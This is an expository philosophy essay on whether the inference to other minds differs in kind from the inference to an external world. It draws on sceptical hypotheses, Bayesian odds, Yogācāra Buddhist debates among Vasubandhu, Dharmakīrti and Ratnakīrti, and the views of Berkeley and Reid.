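# Inferring Other Minds and Inferring an External World: Whether the Two Gaps Differ in Kind

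## The two inferences and the ways they could differ

The problem of the external world and the problem of other minds both belong to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Both start from one person's own experience, including colours, sounds, aches and thoughts. The external world is whatever exists outside that person's mind, which in this debate usually means physical objects, including other people's bodies. An "other mind" is anyone else who has thoughts and experiences. Almost everyone believes in both, but philosophers disagree about what justifies the two beliefs, and some hold that the gap between one's own experience and other minds is deeper than the gap between that experience and physical objects.

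Suppose Ben sits across a table from Anna. Hot coffee spills on her hand, and she winces. Ben immediately believes that there is a table, that a human body is sitting across from him, and that Anna is in pain. He has answered two questions without noticing. The first is whether there is a table and a body, or only colours and shapes in his experience. The second is whether, if there is a body with a scalded hand and a tightened face, anyone feels pain.

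### The two inferences

Written out as inferences, Ben's answers look like this:

| | To the table and the body | To the pain |
|---|---|---|
| What Ben starts from | He has the experience of seeing a brown surface with a human figure behind it, and of feeling something hard under his elbows. | He sees a body much like his own, and its face tightens when hot coffee hits its hand. |
| What links it to the conclusion | Experiences as steady and orderly as these probably come from physical objects. | A human body that behaves like this probably does so because its owner is in pain. |
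| Conclusion | There is a table, and there is a body. | Anna is in pain. |

Bertrand Russell examined the inference in the left-hand column in *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of his book *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He was certain of his "sense-data", meaning the colour and shape that appear to him when he looks at a table and the hardness he feels when he presses it. He asked whether they were signs of something else that stays in the room after he leaves. The linking premise in the right-hand column usually rests on either the argument from analogy (Anna resembles Ben in body and behaviour, and his own winces go with pain) or the idea that pain explains the wince better than anything else does.

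Calling these inferences is a claim about what supports Ben's beliefs. It leaves open how he formed them, and he certainly didn't reason his way to them over the coffee. Anil Gomes, in *Scepticism About Other Minds*, gives the case of someone who sees a friend's car in the driveway and immediately believes that the friend is at home. The justification for that belief may still lie in the connection between the car and the friend. Some philosophers reject inference even in this weaker sense, and hold that people simply perceive objects, or minds, or both.

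### Why neither conclusion is certain

In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Neither of Ben's inferences has that guarantee. Philosophers usually show this with a sceptical hypothesis, a story that fits all of a person's evidence but in which the ordinary belief is false.

For the table, one story is that Ben is a brain in a vat. A machine stimulates his sensory cortex so that he has exactly the experiences he is having now, but there is no table, coffee or Anna. For the pain, one story is that Anna is a philosophical zombie, a physical and functional duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. Her body exists, the nerves in her hand fire and her face tightens, but she feels nothing.

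Grace Helton (2021), in *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, describes a more elaborate case. Someone lives in a physically normal environment, but all the people around them are holograms, designed by a post-human AI and convincing to sight, touch, hearing and smell. Helton calls the holograms "faux-folk" and distinguishes them from zombies, which on the usual view still have beliefs and desires, whereas faux-folk have no mental life at all. Her case therefore puts much more in doubt than the zombie story does. But it also changes the left-hand column, because the holograms have no flesh and blood, and Ben would be wrong about Anna's body as well as her pain. The zombie story is the better test of the step from body to experience because it keeps the body exactly as Ben takes it to be and removes only the feeling.

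Ben cannot rule out the vat story or the zombie story by observing more. If he knocks on the table, he hears a knock, but the vat machine could produce that experience too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* puts this difficulty at the centre of the sceptical argument: any evidence that perception is reliable seems to rely on further perception. If Ben asks Anna whether it hurts and she says yes, he has only observed more behaviour, and a zombie would have said yes too.

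Some theories of mind imply that the zombie story is incoherent. According to behaviourism, anything with the right dispositions to behave thereby has a mind, so the sceptic has no gap to use. Idealists similarly take the table to be a collection of experiences. Each reply closes a gap by changing what the conclusion means, and few philosophers accept either today.

### Everyday doubt and radical doubt

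Most doubt about other people concerns what they think or feel. Ben may wonder whether Anna's hand hurts, or whether she is only startled or pretending. Anita Avramides, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, calls this everyday doubt the "thin" problem. Her "thick" problem is the possibility that everyone else is an automaton that moves as people do but neither thinks nor feels. This problem belongs to philosophy and can lead to solipsism, here the view that one does not know that any other mind exists. Doubts about tables divide the same way. Ben can be wrong about whether a tabletop is oak or veneer, and he can also ask whether there is a table at all.

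Everyday errors, however many, do not justify radical doubt. Descartes argued that the senses' occasional deceptions give no ground for doubting everything they report, and he needed a deceiving demon to justify doubt that broad. Gomes credits Paul Snowdon with a further point about minds. If Anna is pretending to be in pain, she must want to mislead Ben and believe that wincing will do it, so she has a mind. Ben can therefore consider both possibilities, real pain and pretence, and conclude that Anna has a mind in either case.

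Conversely, someone can have no doubt that other minds are present and almost no idea what is in them. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others' Minds* (2025) discusses the philosopher Natalie Duddington's remark, from the 1910s, that people passing strangers in the street are directly aware that these are human beings and not mannequins, but often discern hardly anything more. Duddington compared this to seeing a table without seeing its atoms.

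The same paper describes the emotional weight of the radical doubt. Suspecting that one's children are moving lumps of matter is horrifying in a way that few philosophical suspicions are. Losing other people differs from losing tables in this respect, and the difference probably explains some of the conviction that the problem of other minds must be special. But how much it would hurt to lose something doesn't show how good our reasons are for believing it exists.

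### "Do we know?" and "how do we know?"

A sceptic can press either of two questions about Anna's pain, and Gomes argues that they need to be kept apart. One asks whether Ben knows, given that he could be mistaken. Gomes calls this the problem of error. Applied to Anna, the argument goes as follows:

1. Facing Anna in pain and facing a painless duplicate of Anna are exactly alike from Ben's side.
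2. If they are exactly alike, Ben has the same evidence in both cases.
3. If he has the same evidence, his belief that she is in pain has the same standing in both.
4. Facing the duplicate, he does not know that she is in pain, because she is not.
5. So he does not know it when he faces Anna either.

The same argument works against knowledge of tables if a hallucinated table replaces the duplicate, and against knowledge of the past if we imagine a world that sprang into existence five minutes ago, complete with false memories. The standard replies also apply in each case. Some philosophers deny step 3 and say that facts outside a person can make the difference between knowing and not knowing. Others deny step 1 or step 2. Gomes concludes that the problem of error gives no reason to think that other minds raise a special difficulty, but calls the conclusion provisional, because a reply might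 work for tables and fail for pains. Someone who believes in a fundamental difference could look for such a reply.

The other question is how Ben knows, assuming for the moment that he does. Gomes calls this the problem of sources and presents it as three claims that cannot all be true: (1) anyone who knows something knows it by some means; (2) there is no means of knowing truths about another's mind; (3) people do know truths about other minds. The sceptic rejects the third, and most philosophers who discuss the problem reject the second.

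The middle claim has some appeal because of what philosophers call the asymmetry of access. Ben knows his own experiences directly, but knows Anna's only through her body, words and acts. Alec Hyslop's earlier *Other Minds* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this more carefully, saying that each person *sometimes* knows directly that he or she is in a certain mental state, but *never* knows directly that someone else is. The "sometimes" is there because people can be wrong about themselves, or learn about themselves from others. Hyslop adds that someone without direct knowledge may still have knowledge, even the best kind.

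It is hard to explain how Ben could know that Anna is in pain. Through introspection he can know only his own mind. Perception seems to show him Anna's face but not her pain. Inference from her behaviour seems too weak to many critics, because Ben has matched behaviour with feeling only in his own case. Gomes notes that philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century started from this puzzle rather than from the worry about deception, and *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others' Minds* also treats it as the more troubling of the two.

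The problem of sources shows that the two gaps differ only if we assume, as Gomes does in setting it up, that perception is a source of knowledge about the world around us, including chairs. A philosopher who thinks that only appearances are ever directly present to the mind will say that Ben has a problem of sources about the table too. Even on that view, the two cases differ because Anna has the pain and knows it in a way that Ben does not, whereas nobody has that kind of access to the table.

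### What it means to call a belief a probable inference

Those who think the gaps are alike usually say that belief in other minds and belief in an external world are both probable inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that true premises in an inductive argument support the conclusion to some degree, expressible as a number between 0 and 1, and that they do so largely by counting against the conclusion's rivals. That number can be very close to 1, so a probable inference in this sense need not be weak.

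Bayes' rule says how the number should move when evidence comes in, and its handiest form uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a racehorse at odds of 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

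The prior odds are the odds before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Gomes mentions inferring from a neighbour's recycling bin that she had a party, and invented numbers can illustrate how the rule applies. If she gives a party one Saturday in five, the prior odds are 1 to 4. If her bin overflows with bottles on Sunday after 8 parties in 10 but only 1 quiet Saturday in 10, the likelihood ratio is 8. When the bin is overflowing, the prior odds are multiplied by 8 to give 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, so the probability of a party rises from one fifth to two thirds.

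If the neighbour instead collects empties for the whole street, and her bin overflows on 8 Sundays in 10 whatever she did the night before, the likelihood ratio is 1. Seeing the bottles then leaves the odds at 1 to 4.

Sceptical hypotheses are like the second bin. A sceptic builds the vat story so that Ben would have exactly the experiences he does have, and the zombie story so that Anna would wince exactly as she does. For both the table and the pain, the likelihood ratio against such a rival is 1, so more evidence of the same kind doesn't change the odds, and the comparison depends on how probable the rival was to begin with. Russell relied on this kind of prior consideration when he set aside the hypothesis that life is a dream because it is less simple than the hypothesis of real objects. Deciding whether the zombie story is as easy to set aside would take a fuller comparison of probabilities.

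### Five ways the gaps could differ

"Deeper" can mean several things, and an argument that establishes one of them may leave the others untouched. The gap between behaviour and pain could differ from the gap between experience and table in any of these respects:

- The evidence for other minds could be weaker, so that a reasonable person would be less confident of Anna's pain than of the table.
- It could be impossible, even in principle, for Ben to check directly whether Anna is in pain, while some direct check on the table is possible.
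- Ben might have trouble even forming the idea of a pain that is not his own, and have no such trouble with the idea of a table that nobody is looking at.
- Tables might be things that people can perceive, and other people's experiences things that they cannot.
- Knowledge of the physical world might need to capture only structure, meaning how things are related and what they do, while knowledge of Anna's pain would have to capture its quality, what it is like in itself.

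A difference in the strength of evidence would be one of degree. The other four differences, if real, look more like differences in kind, though someone who accepts one of them may still think probable inference can bridge both gaps.

### Bodies first, minds second

The inference to other minds, in the right-hand column of the table, starts where the inference to an external world ends, by assuming that bodies exist. Russell argued that since people's only grounds for believing in other minds are what they observe of bodies, anyone who cannot be sure of bodies can be even less sure of minds. Recent writers mostly assume bodies without defending the assumption. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others' Minds* assumes a material world of chairs and pebbles that people can know, and asks only about the other subjects in it.

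If Ben has to infer the existence of Anna's body from his experience, and then infer her pain from her body, he needs two inferences to reach her pain and only one to reach her body. The extra step makes other minds harder to know in a sense that nobody need dispute. The dispute is about whether the inference from body to pain, taken by itself, is of the same kind as the inference from experience to body.

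Helton has argued for a dependence in the opposite direction. Much of what a typical adult believes about the world concerns or depends on other minds, including beliefs about friendships, political affairs, religious practices and artistic movements. A person who does not know that other minds exist loses all of that knowledge. Helton concludes that for creatures like us solipsism is itself a form of external-world scepticism, the view that people do not know things about the world outside their minds. The argument shows that doubt about minds undermines much of our other knowledge, but it leaves intact Ben's knowledge that there is a table in front of him, so it does not show that the two inferences are the same.

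Someone could also accept other minds but deny that bodies exist outside them, holding that Ben and Anna both exist while the table is only an appearance to each of them. Someone who holds this view cannot use Anna's body, as a thing outside Ben's mind, as evidence of her pain, and has to explain what other evidence Ben could have.

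## Buddhist idealists on other minds without external objects

Philosophers of the Yogācāra school of Indian Buddhism denied that objects exist outside consciousness, but several still believed in many minds. They argued for centuries over what evidence anyone could then have of another mind.

Vasubandhu wrote the *Twenty Verses*, a short defence of the school's central doctrine, in the fourth or fifth century. Dharmakīrti wrote a *Proof of the Existence of Other Streams of Consciousness*, which Katsura, in *Dharmakīrti's Santānāntarasiddhi*, describes as one of the first independent treatises on other minds. Scholars have usually placed Dharmakīrti in the seventh century, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports arguments for the sixth. Ratnakīrti, a scholar at the Vikramaśīla monastery in the first half of the eleventh century, argued that such a proof must fail.

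### Nothing but mind

The school called its doctrine "mind only" or "cognition only". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctrine implies that the sensible world depends for its nature and existence on a mind's cognising it, which is why Western philosophers usually call it idealism. On this view, when Ben sees the table, there is an experience of a brown surface and no table behind it. Scholars dispute whether Vasubandhu meant anything so strong. Lion's Roar's *Mere Perception in Vasubandhu's Twenty Verses* explains that the *Twenty Verses* is the usual source for the idealist reading. The later debate about other minds makes sense only if we adopt the idealist reading.

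Vasubandhu argued that experience doesn't need external objects, since dreamers see gardens and people that are not there. He answered the objection that people would notice if waking life were like this by saying that dreamers don't notice until they wake up. He thought ordinary people are still asleep in this sense, and that only Buddhist insight wakes them.

He also argued that external objects make no sense. If the ground were one undivided thing, a single step would cross all of it. If instead it consisted of atoms without parts, an atom touched by six others from six directions would have six sides and therefore parts. If it had no parts, all seven would occupy the same place, and no heap of atoms could be bigger than one atom.

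### Why the charge of solipsism arises

Anyone who accepts these arguments seems to be heading toward solipsism, in the strong sense that only one's own mind exists. Henkel (2012), in *How to Avoid Solipsism While Remaining an Idealist*, gives two reasons. The first is that people agree about what they perceive. If Ben and Anna describe the same tree and there is no tree, the easiest explanation is that Anna and her description are also ideas in Ben's mind. The second is parsimony. If Ben should give up his belief in the table because his experience can be explained without it, he should apparently also give up his belief in Anna's mind, which he has never experienced.

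Buddhists had religious reasons to accept other minds. Katsura points out that if there are no other beings, saving them is pointless, and nobody can explain the power of knowing others' minds that tradition ascribed to the Buddha. But admitting minds besides one's own is a step towards admitting things outside one's own consciousness.

Vasubandhu assumed that other minds exist and used them to explain some of what external objects would otherwise explain. An opponent asked how good and bad teachers could influence anyone if teachers have no bodies or voices. Vasubandhu answered that beings influence one another directly, when an event in one stream of consciousness causes an event in another. On this view, an event in Anna's stream causes Ben's experience of a wince. The opponent also asked how a butcher could be guilty of killing sheep if neither he nor the sheep have bodies. Vasubandhu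 answered that one mind can harm another, and he cited a scripture in which the anger of sages emptied whole forests.

### Dharmakīrti's proof

Dharmakīrti tried to prove what Vasubandhu had assumed. He speaks of "streams of consciousness" because Buddhists deny that there is an unchanging self behind a person's experiences. He grants that nobody perceives another stream in the ordinary way, so Ben has to infer Anna's from her speech and movements. In Henkel's reconstruction, the inference goes roughly like this:

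1. Ben experiences certain actions, such as words and purposeful movements.
2. Actions of that type have their cause in consciousness.
3. These actions do not have their cause in Ben's consciousness.
4. So they have their cause in another consciousness, and at least one other consciousness exists.

Ben supports step 2 from his own actions, since he speaks when he intends to and not otherwise. He supports step 3 on the grounds that he would be aware of the intention if it were his. In Dharmakīrti's theory, inference reaches only general features of things, so Ben learns that some intention lies behind the words but not how it feels to have it.

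The proof resembles the argument from analogy that John Stuart Mill gave in the nineteenth century, and the scholar R. K. Sharma criticised it as one. Dharmakīrti admits that a person's movements can come from someone else's will, as when somebody pushes Ben down the stairs. Sharma objected that Ben's movements then have no fixed connection with his own intentions, so the analogy loses its basis. Henkel replies that the proof is an argument by remainder, which begins with a claim about purposeful actions in general and then rules out one possible source for some of them. Henkel is right about its form, but the general claim in step 2 needs support, and Ben can still draw only on his own case for it.

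### Why the idealist may use the same inference

Dharmakīrti mainly tried to show that a realist about external objects is no better placed than an idealist to infer other minds. Realists think that they infer Anna's pain from the movement of a physical body. Dharmakīrti replies that if the movement alone were enough, without anyone perceiving it, everyone would know about every mind, including minds behind movements they had never seen. So the realist must rely on an experience of a moving body, and the idealist has the same experience.

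This argument succeeds against anyone who thinks the idealist lacks evidence the realist has, but it doesn't settle whether the two can explain that evidence equally well. A realist can trace Ben's experience back through light and Anna's face to her pain. An idealist has to say that her mental state affects his experience with nothing physical in between, and must also explain why Anna and a third person at the table see the same wince.

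Dharmakīrti explains agreement between people's experiences by saying that similar causes have similar effects. Two people with the same eye disease may both see two moons, although there is no second moon. On this account, if Ben and Anna have similar histories and similar ways of perceiving, they will have similar experiences without a shared object. The obvious objection is that both patients are looking at a real moon. A dream would avoid this problem, but dreamers don't agree with one another.

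Dreams cause a more serious problem too. Ben can dream of a conversation with someone who isn't there, and the dream figure's words will seem to come from a mind other than his own. If experienced speech can occur without another speaker, it looks like an unreliable sign of one. Dharmakīrti makes three replies:

- A realist has the same trouble, because realists also dream of people talking.
- The inference is valid inside the dream, since the dreamer who acts on it succeeds, and the conversation goes on. The mistake is to carry the conclusion over into waking life.
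- Dream figures may depend, after a delay, on earlier contact with real minds. Dharmakīrti's wording here is obscure, but Henkel finds this reading plausible and compares it with evidence that people blind from birth have dreams without sight.

The second reply uses Dharmakīrti's general test of truth, which is whether action based on a belief succeeds. Henkel applies this test to a talking bird. Unlike a person, the bird doesn't keep a conversation going, so anyone who tries to discuss something with it will soon be frustrated and will conclude that its words express the intention of whoever first spoke them.

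But the test weakens the proof as much as it protects it, because a dreamed companion passes it despite having no mind of her own. If "valid" means only that the inference leads to successful conversation, the inference can be valid when nobody else is there. Ben has then learned that treating Anna as a conscious being is useful, but not that she is one.

### Ratnakīrti's refutation

Ratnakīrti accepted Dharmakīrti's idealism but rejected his proof of other minds. He agreed that nobody perceives another's mind, and argued that nobody can infer one either. He compared the case with inferring fire from smoke. When Ben sees smoke on a distant hill, he can infer a fire because he has seen fires produce smoke and would see this one if he went nearer. But going nearer to Anna would never let him perceive her intention, because he would only have more experiences of her face and voice.

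Dharmakīrti could answer that Ben has observed intention causing speech in his own case, and that the inference concerns intention in general. Ratnakīrti denied that Ben's intentions and another person's are of the same kind. Traditional Indian physiology included an unseen "fire of digestion" in the belly. Although it is called fire, nobody infers it from smoke, because the fires known to cause smoke are visible. Similarly, the intentions Ben knows to cause speech are ones he can be aware of, so an intention he could never be aware of is, for this purpose, a different kind of thing with the same name.

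This shows only that other minds are unproved, and an opponent pointed out to Ratnakīrti that their non-existence is unproved too. He answered with an argument from his teacher Jñānaśrīmitra. To know that two things are distinct, one must be aware of both. Ben is aware of only one stream, so he can never find a boundary between it and another. He also cannot establish that the two are identical, since that would require the same awareness of both. Ratnakīrti concluded that the distinction between one's own mind and another's has no basis, and that a mind distinct from one's own therefore does not exist.

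The inference from "Ben could not know of a boundary" to "there is no boundary" looks too quick. Ratnakīrti defended it by arguing that an idealist who accepts a distinct mind that never appears in awareness has no ground for rejecting distinct physical objects that never appear in awareness.

### Conventional and ultimate existence

Ratnakīrti holds that other minds, like external objects, exist conventionally but not ultimately. Buddhist philosophers distinguish what exists conventionally, which is what people can rely on in everyday life, from what exists ultimately, which is what a correct account of reality would include. Someone who sees a glass of water, reaches for it and drinks has a reliable awareness of a glass, although in Ratnakīrti's view there is ultimately no glass outside awareness. In a passage translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ratnakīrti*,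 he explains that he is describing how things are in reality and leaves everyday doubts about other minds as they are. The Buddhist path of compassion towards all beings can therefore continue at the conventional level.

On Ratnakīrti's account, only a single awareness ultimately exists, and its many aspects, such as colours, sounds, tastes and pleasures, all appear together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ratnakīrti*, this makes him a solipsist in the sense that there is only one awareness. Indian Philosophy Blog's *Solipsism in Sanskrit philosophy* (2023) likewise lists him among Buddhists who accepted solipsism as a consequence of idealism. But he treats the distinction between persons as part of the same everyday error as the idea of external objects, so neither Ben's mind nor Anna's ultimately exists as the mind of a separate person.

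Perrett (2017), in *Buddhist idealism and the problem of other minds*, concludes that Dharmakīrti and Ratnakīrti were working on different problems. Dharmakīrti asked how we know of other minds, while Ratnakīrti asked whether we have a workable concept of a mind other than our own.

### Meditators who perceive other minds

Buddhists believed that advanced meditators could know what others were thinking, and so get closer to another's mind than Ben can. If such people exist, other minds might be open to inspection, as the fire on the hill is.

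Vasubandhu discussed meditators said to know other minds because an opponent had used them to argue against "mind only". The opponent argued that either these meditators don't know other minds and shouldn't be credited with the power, or they do, in which case they know something outside their own consciousness and "mind only" is false. Nasu (2019), in *The Knowledge of Others' Minds in the Viṃśatikāvṛtti*, sets out the reply. Vasubandhu held that this knowledge is false because it does not show the other mind as it is, and that people's knowledge of their own minds is false in the same way. Both kinds of knowledge divide experience into something that grasps and something that is grasped, a division that does not exist in reality and that is absent only from the Buddha's wisdom.

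The reply counts against the asymmetry of access between one's own mind and other minds, because Vasubandhu denies that anyone short of a Buddha knows even their own mind as it really is. But it doesn't fully answer the opponent, because a mind that a meditator knows badly still exists outside the meditator's own. The objection therefore refutes "mind only" if the phrase means that only one's own mind exists, but not if it means that only minds exist.

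Dharmakīrti's principles imply that a meditator grasps at best a likeness of another's mind. He held that whatever appears in an awareness is part of that awareness, so when a meditator perceives Anna's pain, what appears must be the meditator's own state. Twentieth-century philosophers made much the same objection to telepathy. When Ratnakīrti had to explain how two forms could appear to a meditator at once, he fell back on Dharmakīrti's statement that the state of such people is "inconceivable".

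Two Chinese members of the school, Xuanzang (602–664) and his pupil Kuiji, instead compared awareness of another's mind to a mirror. Interpreters have usually taken the mirror to stand for copying or projecting, which would again mean that the perceiver is aware only of a likeness of the other mind. In *Through the Mirror*, Li (2019) argues that the mirror stands for revealing, and that the two monks thought people perceive one another's minds when they meet as "I" and "you".

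### Whether the reasons against objects also count against minds

The idealists had several arguments against external objects, and some count more against Anna's mind than others. Vasubandhu's argument about atoms doesn't apply to it, because the argument concerns things that fill space and have sides, and a pain is not made of smaller pains lying next to one another. Ratnakīrti himself insisted that awareness, unlike matter, could not consist of atoms. Someone convinced by Vasubandhu's argument could therefore reject bodies as incoherent without rejecting minds on the same grounds.

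The argument from dreams and economy is more dangerous for the idealist. One stream of consciousness can produce a whole dream full of people, so one stream might produce everything that Ben experiences. The idealist can reply that Ben already knows that consciousness exists, so Anna's mind would be another thing of a familiar kind, whereas matter would be a new kind of thing. This reply is fair if economy means positing few kinds of things. If it means positing few things, the idealist should posit Anna's mind only if it explains something that Ben's stream alone could not.

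Dharmakīrti's own argument for idealism is the hardest to assess. He argues that blue and awareness of blue are not distinct, because nobody ever finds blue apart from awareness of it. Henkel describes how Ratnakīrti used the same reasoning against Dharmakīrti. Ben never finds Anna's anger apart from his awareness of it, so these are not distinct either. Whether this objection succeeds largely depends on whose awareness the argument concerns. If everything must belong to *some* awareness, the argument rules out a table that nobody perceives but not Anna's pain, because Anna is aware of it. If everything must belong to *Ben's* awareness, it rules out both. To reject external objects but keep other minds, Dharmakīrti needs the weaker claim. Ratnakīrti can ask how Ben could have established even that, having only ever examined his own awareness. But this limitation gives Ben no reason to accept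 the stronger claim.

Ratnakīrti's demand that a hidden cause be one that Ben could perceive applies equally to tables and pains. Ben can't compare his experience with a table outside it, and he can't have Anna's experience. But the demand may be too strict even for Ratnakīrti. Ben's present awareness contains only itself, not the moments before it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ratnakīrti very probably held that awareness belongs to a chain of causes and effects even in the final analysis, and his account of how people reach enlightenment relies on such a chain. If earlier moments can be real without appearing in the present one, the absence of Anna's pain from Ben's awareness doesn't by itself show that her pain is unreal.

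Henkel suggests another way out for the idealist. Ben's belief in another stream could amount to the claim that some of his experiences have a cause outside his own stream, which he can only infer. The belief would then be about more than Ben. But he would believe very little about the cause, which might be many minds like his or a single mind quite unlike any human one. Henkel concedes that this comes close to the position of the eighteenth-century idealist George Berkeley, who held that God causes what people perceive.

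## From Berkeley to Russell: bodies, minds and probable inference

René Descartes set the terms of the modern European debate in 1641. He noted that the senses sometimes deceive people, then that he might be dreaming, and finally that a demon might be making a nonexistent world appear to him. That left him sure only of his own mind and of how things seemed to him, and he tried to recover everything else by proving that God exists and would not deceive him.

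Descartes wrote little about other people's minds, but his successors soon disagreed about how we know them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicolas Malebranche held in the 1670s that people know their own minds through consciousness, bodies through ideas, and other people's minds only by conjecture. Antoine Arnauld answered in 1683 that we know other minds through ideas too, because we have ideas of other people's bodies and can infer from these that those people have minds. This is arguably an early version of the argument from analogy.

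Malebranche took it for granted that other people have minds, but he doubted whether they have the same sensations, since eyes and ears vary from person to person and the same object might look different to each. Even this modest doubt is a problem for Arnauld, whose reasoning is only as good as the likeness between one person's body and another's.

### Berkeley: perceiving bodies and inferring people

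George Berkeley used the word "idea" for anything a person immediately perceives, such as a colour, a shape or a feeling of warmth. In a 1710 treatise he argued that bodies are collections of ideas. For example, certain colours, tastes and textures regularly occur together, and people call the collection an apple. When Berkeley said that the table in his study existed, he meant that he saw and felt it, or would if he were in the study, or that some other mind was perceiving it.

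Other philosophers thought that ideas were copies of material things outside the mind. Berkeley asked how anyone could know this. He argued that the senses supply only ideas, and that reason could infer bodies from ideas only if the two were necessarily connected, which dreams show they are not. He also refused to accept matter as a probable hypothesis. Its defenders admitted that they could not explain how a body acts on a mind, so adding bodies did not explain why people have the ideas they do. He then described what is essentially the vat story. He asked his readers to suppose that there were no bodies, and that a mind had the same ideas as theirs in the same order. That mind would have exactly their reasons for believing in bodies.

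Berkeley treated minds differently because he thought that no idea, being passive, could resemble a mind, which wills and perceives. When Ben meets Anna, he perceives colours, shapes, movements and sounds, but not Anna herself, if "Anna" means the one who thinks and feels. On Berkeley's view, Ben takes the movements and sounds as signs of an agent like himself, and knows her only through them.

So for Berkeley, Ben needs only one inference to reach Anna's pain, not two. He needs none to reach her body, because it consists of ideas he already has.

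Most of Ben's ideas, such as those of trees and weather, don't depend on any human will, and Berkeley concluded from their order and regularity that God produces them. He thought the evidence for God was better than the evidence for any human being, since God's effects are far more numerous. He also held that Anna can will only the movements of her own limbs, and that whether Ben perceives them depends on God.

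Scholars disagree about what kind of inference leads to Anna's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that J. O. Urmson found an early argument from analogy in Berkeley, while Jonathan Bennett and Lorne Falkenstein read him as arguing from effects to causes, as he does in the case of God. Berkeley gives some support to both readings, since he says that we know other spirits by means of our own soul, which serves as an image of them, and also through the ideas they excite in us.

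Whichever reading is right, Berkeley's case against matter also threatens belief in other minds. He argues that a mind could have all of Ben's ideas without any bodies existing, but God could also give Ben all his ideas of Anna, including her wince, without Anna existing. Berkeley can answer that he found matter contradictory as well as unnecessary, whereas Ben knows from his own case what a mind is and finds no contradiction in a second one. But this shows only that Anna could exist. Berkeley's only evidence that she does is her movements and words, and he has already said that God is directly responsible for Ben's perceiving them.

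### Reid's complaint

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that this line of argument ended in solipsism. Eilan's *On Knowing I am Not Alone in the Universe* quotes his complaint that Berkeley's principles reduce the people closest to him to "a parcel of ideas in my own mind". Reid imagined Berkeley replying that he had abolished only the material world and left all minds in place. This did not comfort Reid, because he could not see those minds or their ideas and they could not see his, so they meant no more to him than inhabitants of the moon.

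Berkeley would protest that he never identified a friend with a parcel of ideas, since the friend is a mind that makes itself known through those ideas. But Reid had a more exact objection. He pointed out that infants learn of their mothers, brothers and nurses through their senses, and that everything we are told also reaches us through them. If we can learn nothing through the senses about anything outside our own minds, we can learn nothing through them about other people either. Reid therefore held that we know other minds by way of bodies, and that whoever gives up the material world gives up human company too.

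Eilan adds that Reid would not have thought it much better to hear that his friends very probably exist. She calls this the "Friends and Family Challenge". Anyone who accepts it must explain how our relations with people we know well help us know that we are not alone, in a way that makes solipsism absurd and not just unlikely. Probable inference seems unsuited to this. Reid would have expected that, since he thought it was a mistake to look for an inference at all.

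### Reid's first principles

Reid thought that Berkeley had reasoned correctly from a false premise, shared with Descartes and Locke, that we immediately perceive only ideas in our own minds. Philosophers who accept this premise need an argument for the existence of bodies, and Reid thought every argument they had produced was feeble. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he mentions Locke's fallback position that we have enough evidence of external objects to pursue what is good for us and avoid what is harmful, and remarks that people who deny matter would grant that much.

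Thomas Reid offered a list of "first principles", beliefs that people are entitled to hold without deriving them from anything else. One is that the things we clearly perceive by our senses really exist. Another is that the people we talk with are alive and think. A third is that certain facial expressions, tones of voice and gestures indicate certain thoughts and feelings. For Reid, belief in bodies and belief in minds therefore have the same standing, because neither is inferred.

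Reid supported the principle about other people with the case of an infant and its nurse. Before it is a year old, a child asks, refuses, threatens and begs, clings to its nurse in danger, and is unhappy when she is displeased. Reid thought it could not do these things unless it believed that she was a thinking being. The child can't have reached this belief by reasoning, since it can't yet reason. Reid held that the external senses could not supply the belief either, because no one can see or touch life and intelligence. He concluded that nature supplies it. Adults can't defend the belief any better. A man asked why he thinks his friend is a living creature might have no reason that wouldn't apply equally to a watch or a puppet, but showing him this would not make him doubt it.

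Reid had a neater argument about facial expressions. People learn that smoke is a sign of fire by seeing the two together. But an observer sees the frown and never the anger, so he could not first learn by observation that the two go together. He must know of the connection in some other way.

He then compared the two kinds of belief. When he grasps an ivory ball, he has a sensation of touch that is neither round nor hard. He cannot infer from it that any body exists, yet it brings a belief in a round, hard ball. When he looks at an expressive face, he sees only shapes and colours, yet the sight brings a belief in someone's anger or grief. In each case, he passes from a sign to what it signifies by a natural disposition that he cannot justify further.

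This is perhaps the clearest early statement of the view that the two gaps are alike, in that inference bridges neither. But it also contains a difference that Reid did not dwell on. He called the capacity to read faces closely analogous to the external senses but counted it as separate, because we do not perceive minds through the senses. It also depends on the senses, since we must perceive a face before we can read it.

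Mill later said that Reid had overlooked the observer's own case. Ben has never seen anger behind anyone else's frown, but he has frowned and been angry at the same time. This answers part of Reid's argument, but Ben feels his own face from inside and rarely sees it, whereas he has to interpret Anna's face by sight. A baby who cries at an angry look has probably never connected that look with its own anger, so Reid seems right that we don't *acquire* the ability to read expressions by analogy, though this leaves open whether analogy could justify it afterwards.

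Someone might object that Reid has simply declared the disputed beliefs to be beyond dispute. He did think that first principles admit no direct proof, but he gave several ways of supporting them:

- A sceptic who accepts one natural faculty while rejecting another is inconsistent. Those who doubt the senses usually trust consciousness, which tells them that they are in pain or are thinking, and Reid saw no reason to treat the two differently.
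- People everywhere hold the belief, and nobody can point to a cause that would have misled them all.
- The belief appears too early in life for education or bad reasoning to have produced it.
- Anyone who tried to live without it would behave absurdly.

The point about inconsistency is the strongest, though a sceptic can reply that the senses have been found to be wrong, whereas nobody has been found to be wrong in thinking that he was in pain. The point about early belief is harder to defend because, as Reid conceded, small children also attribute thought to inanimate things. He called this a harmless error on the safe side, which experience and maturer judgement correct. But if judgement can tell the nurse from the doll, it must rely on some difference between them, and a sceptic will ask why that difference is a sign of thought.

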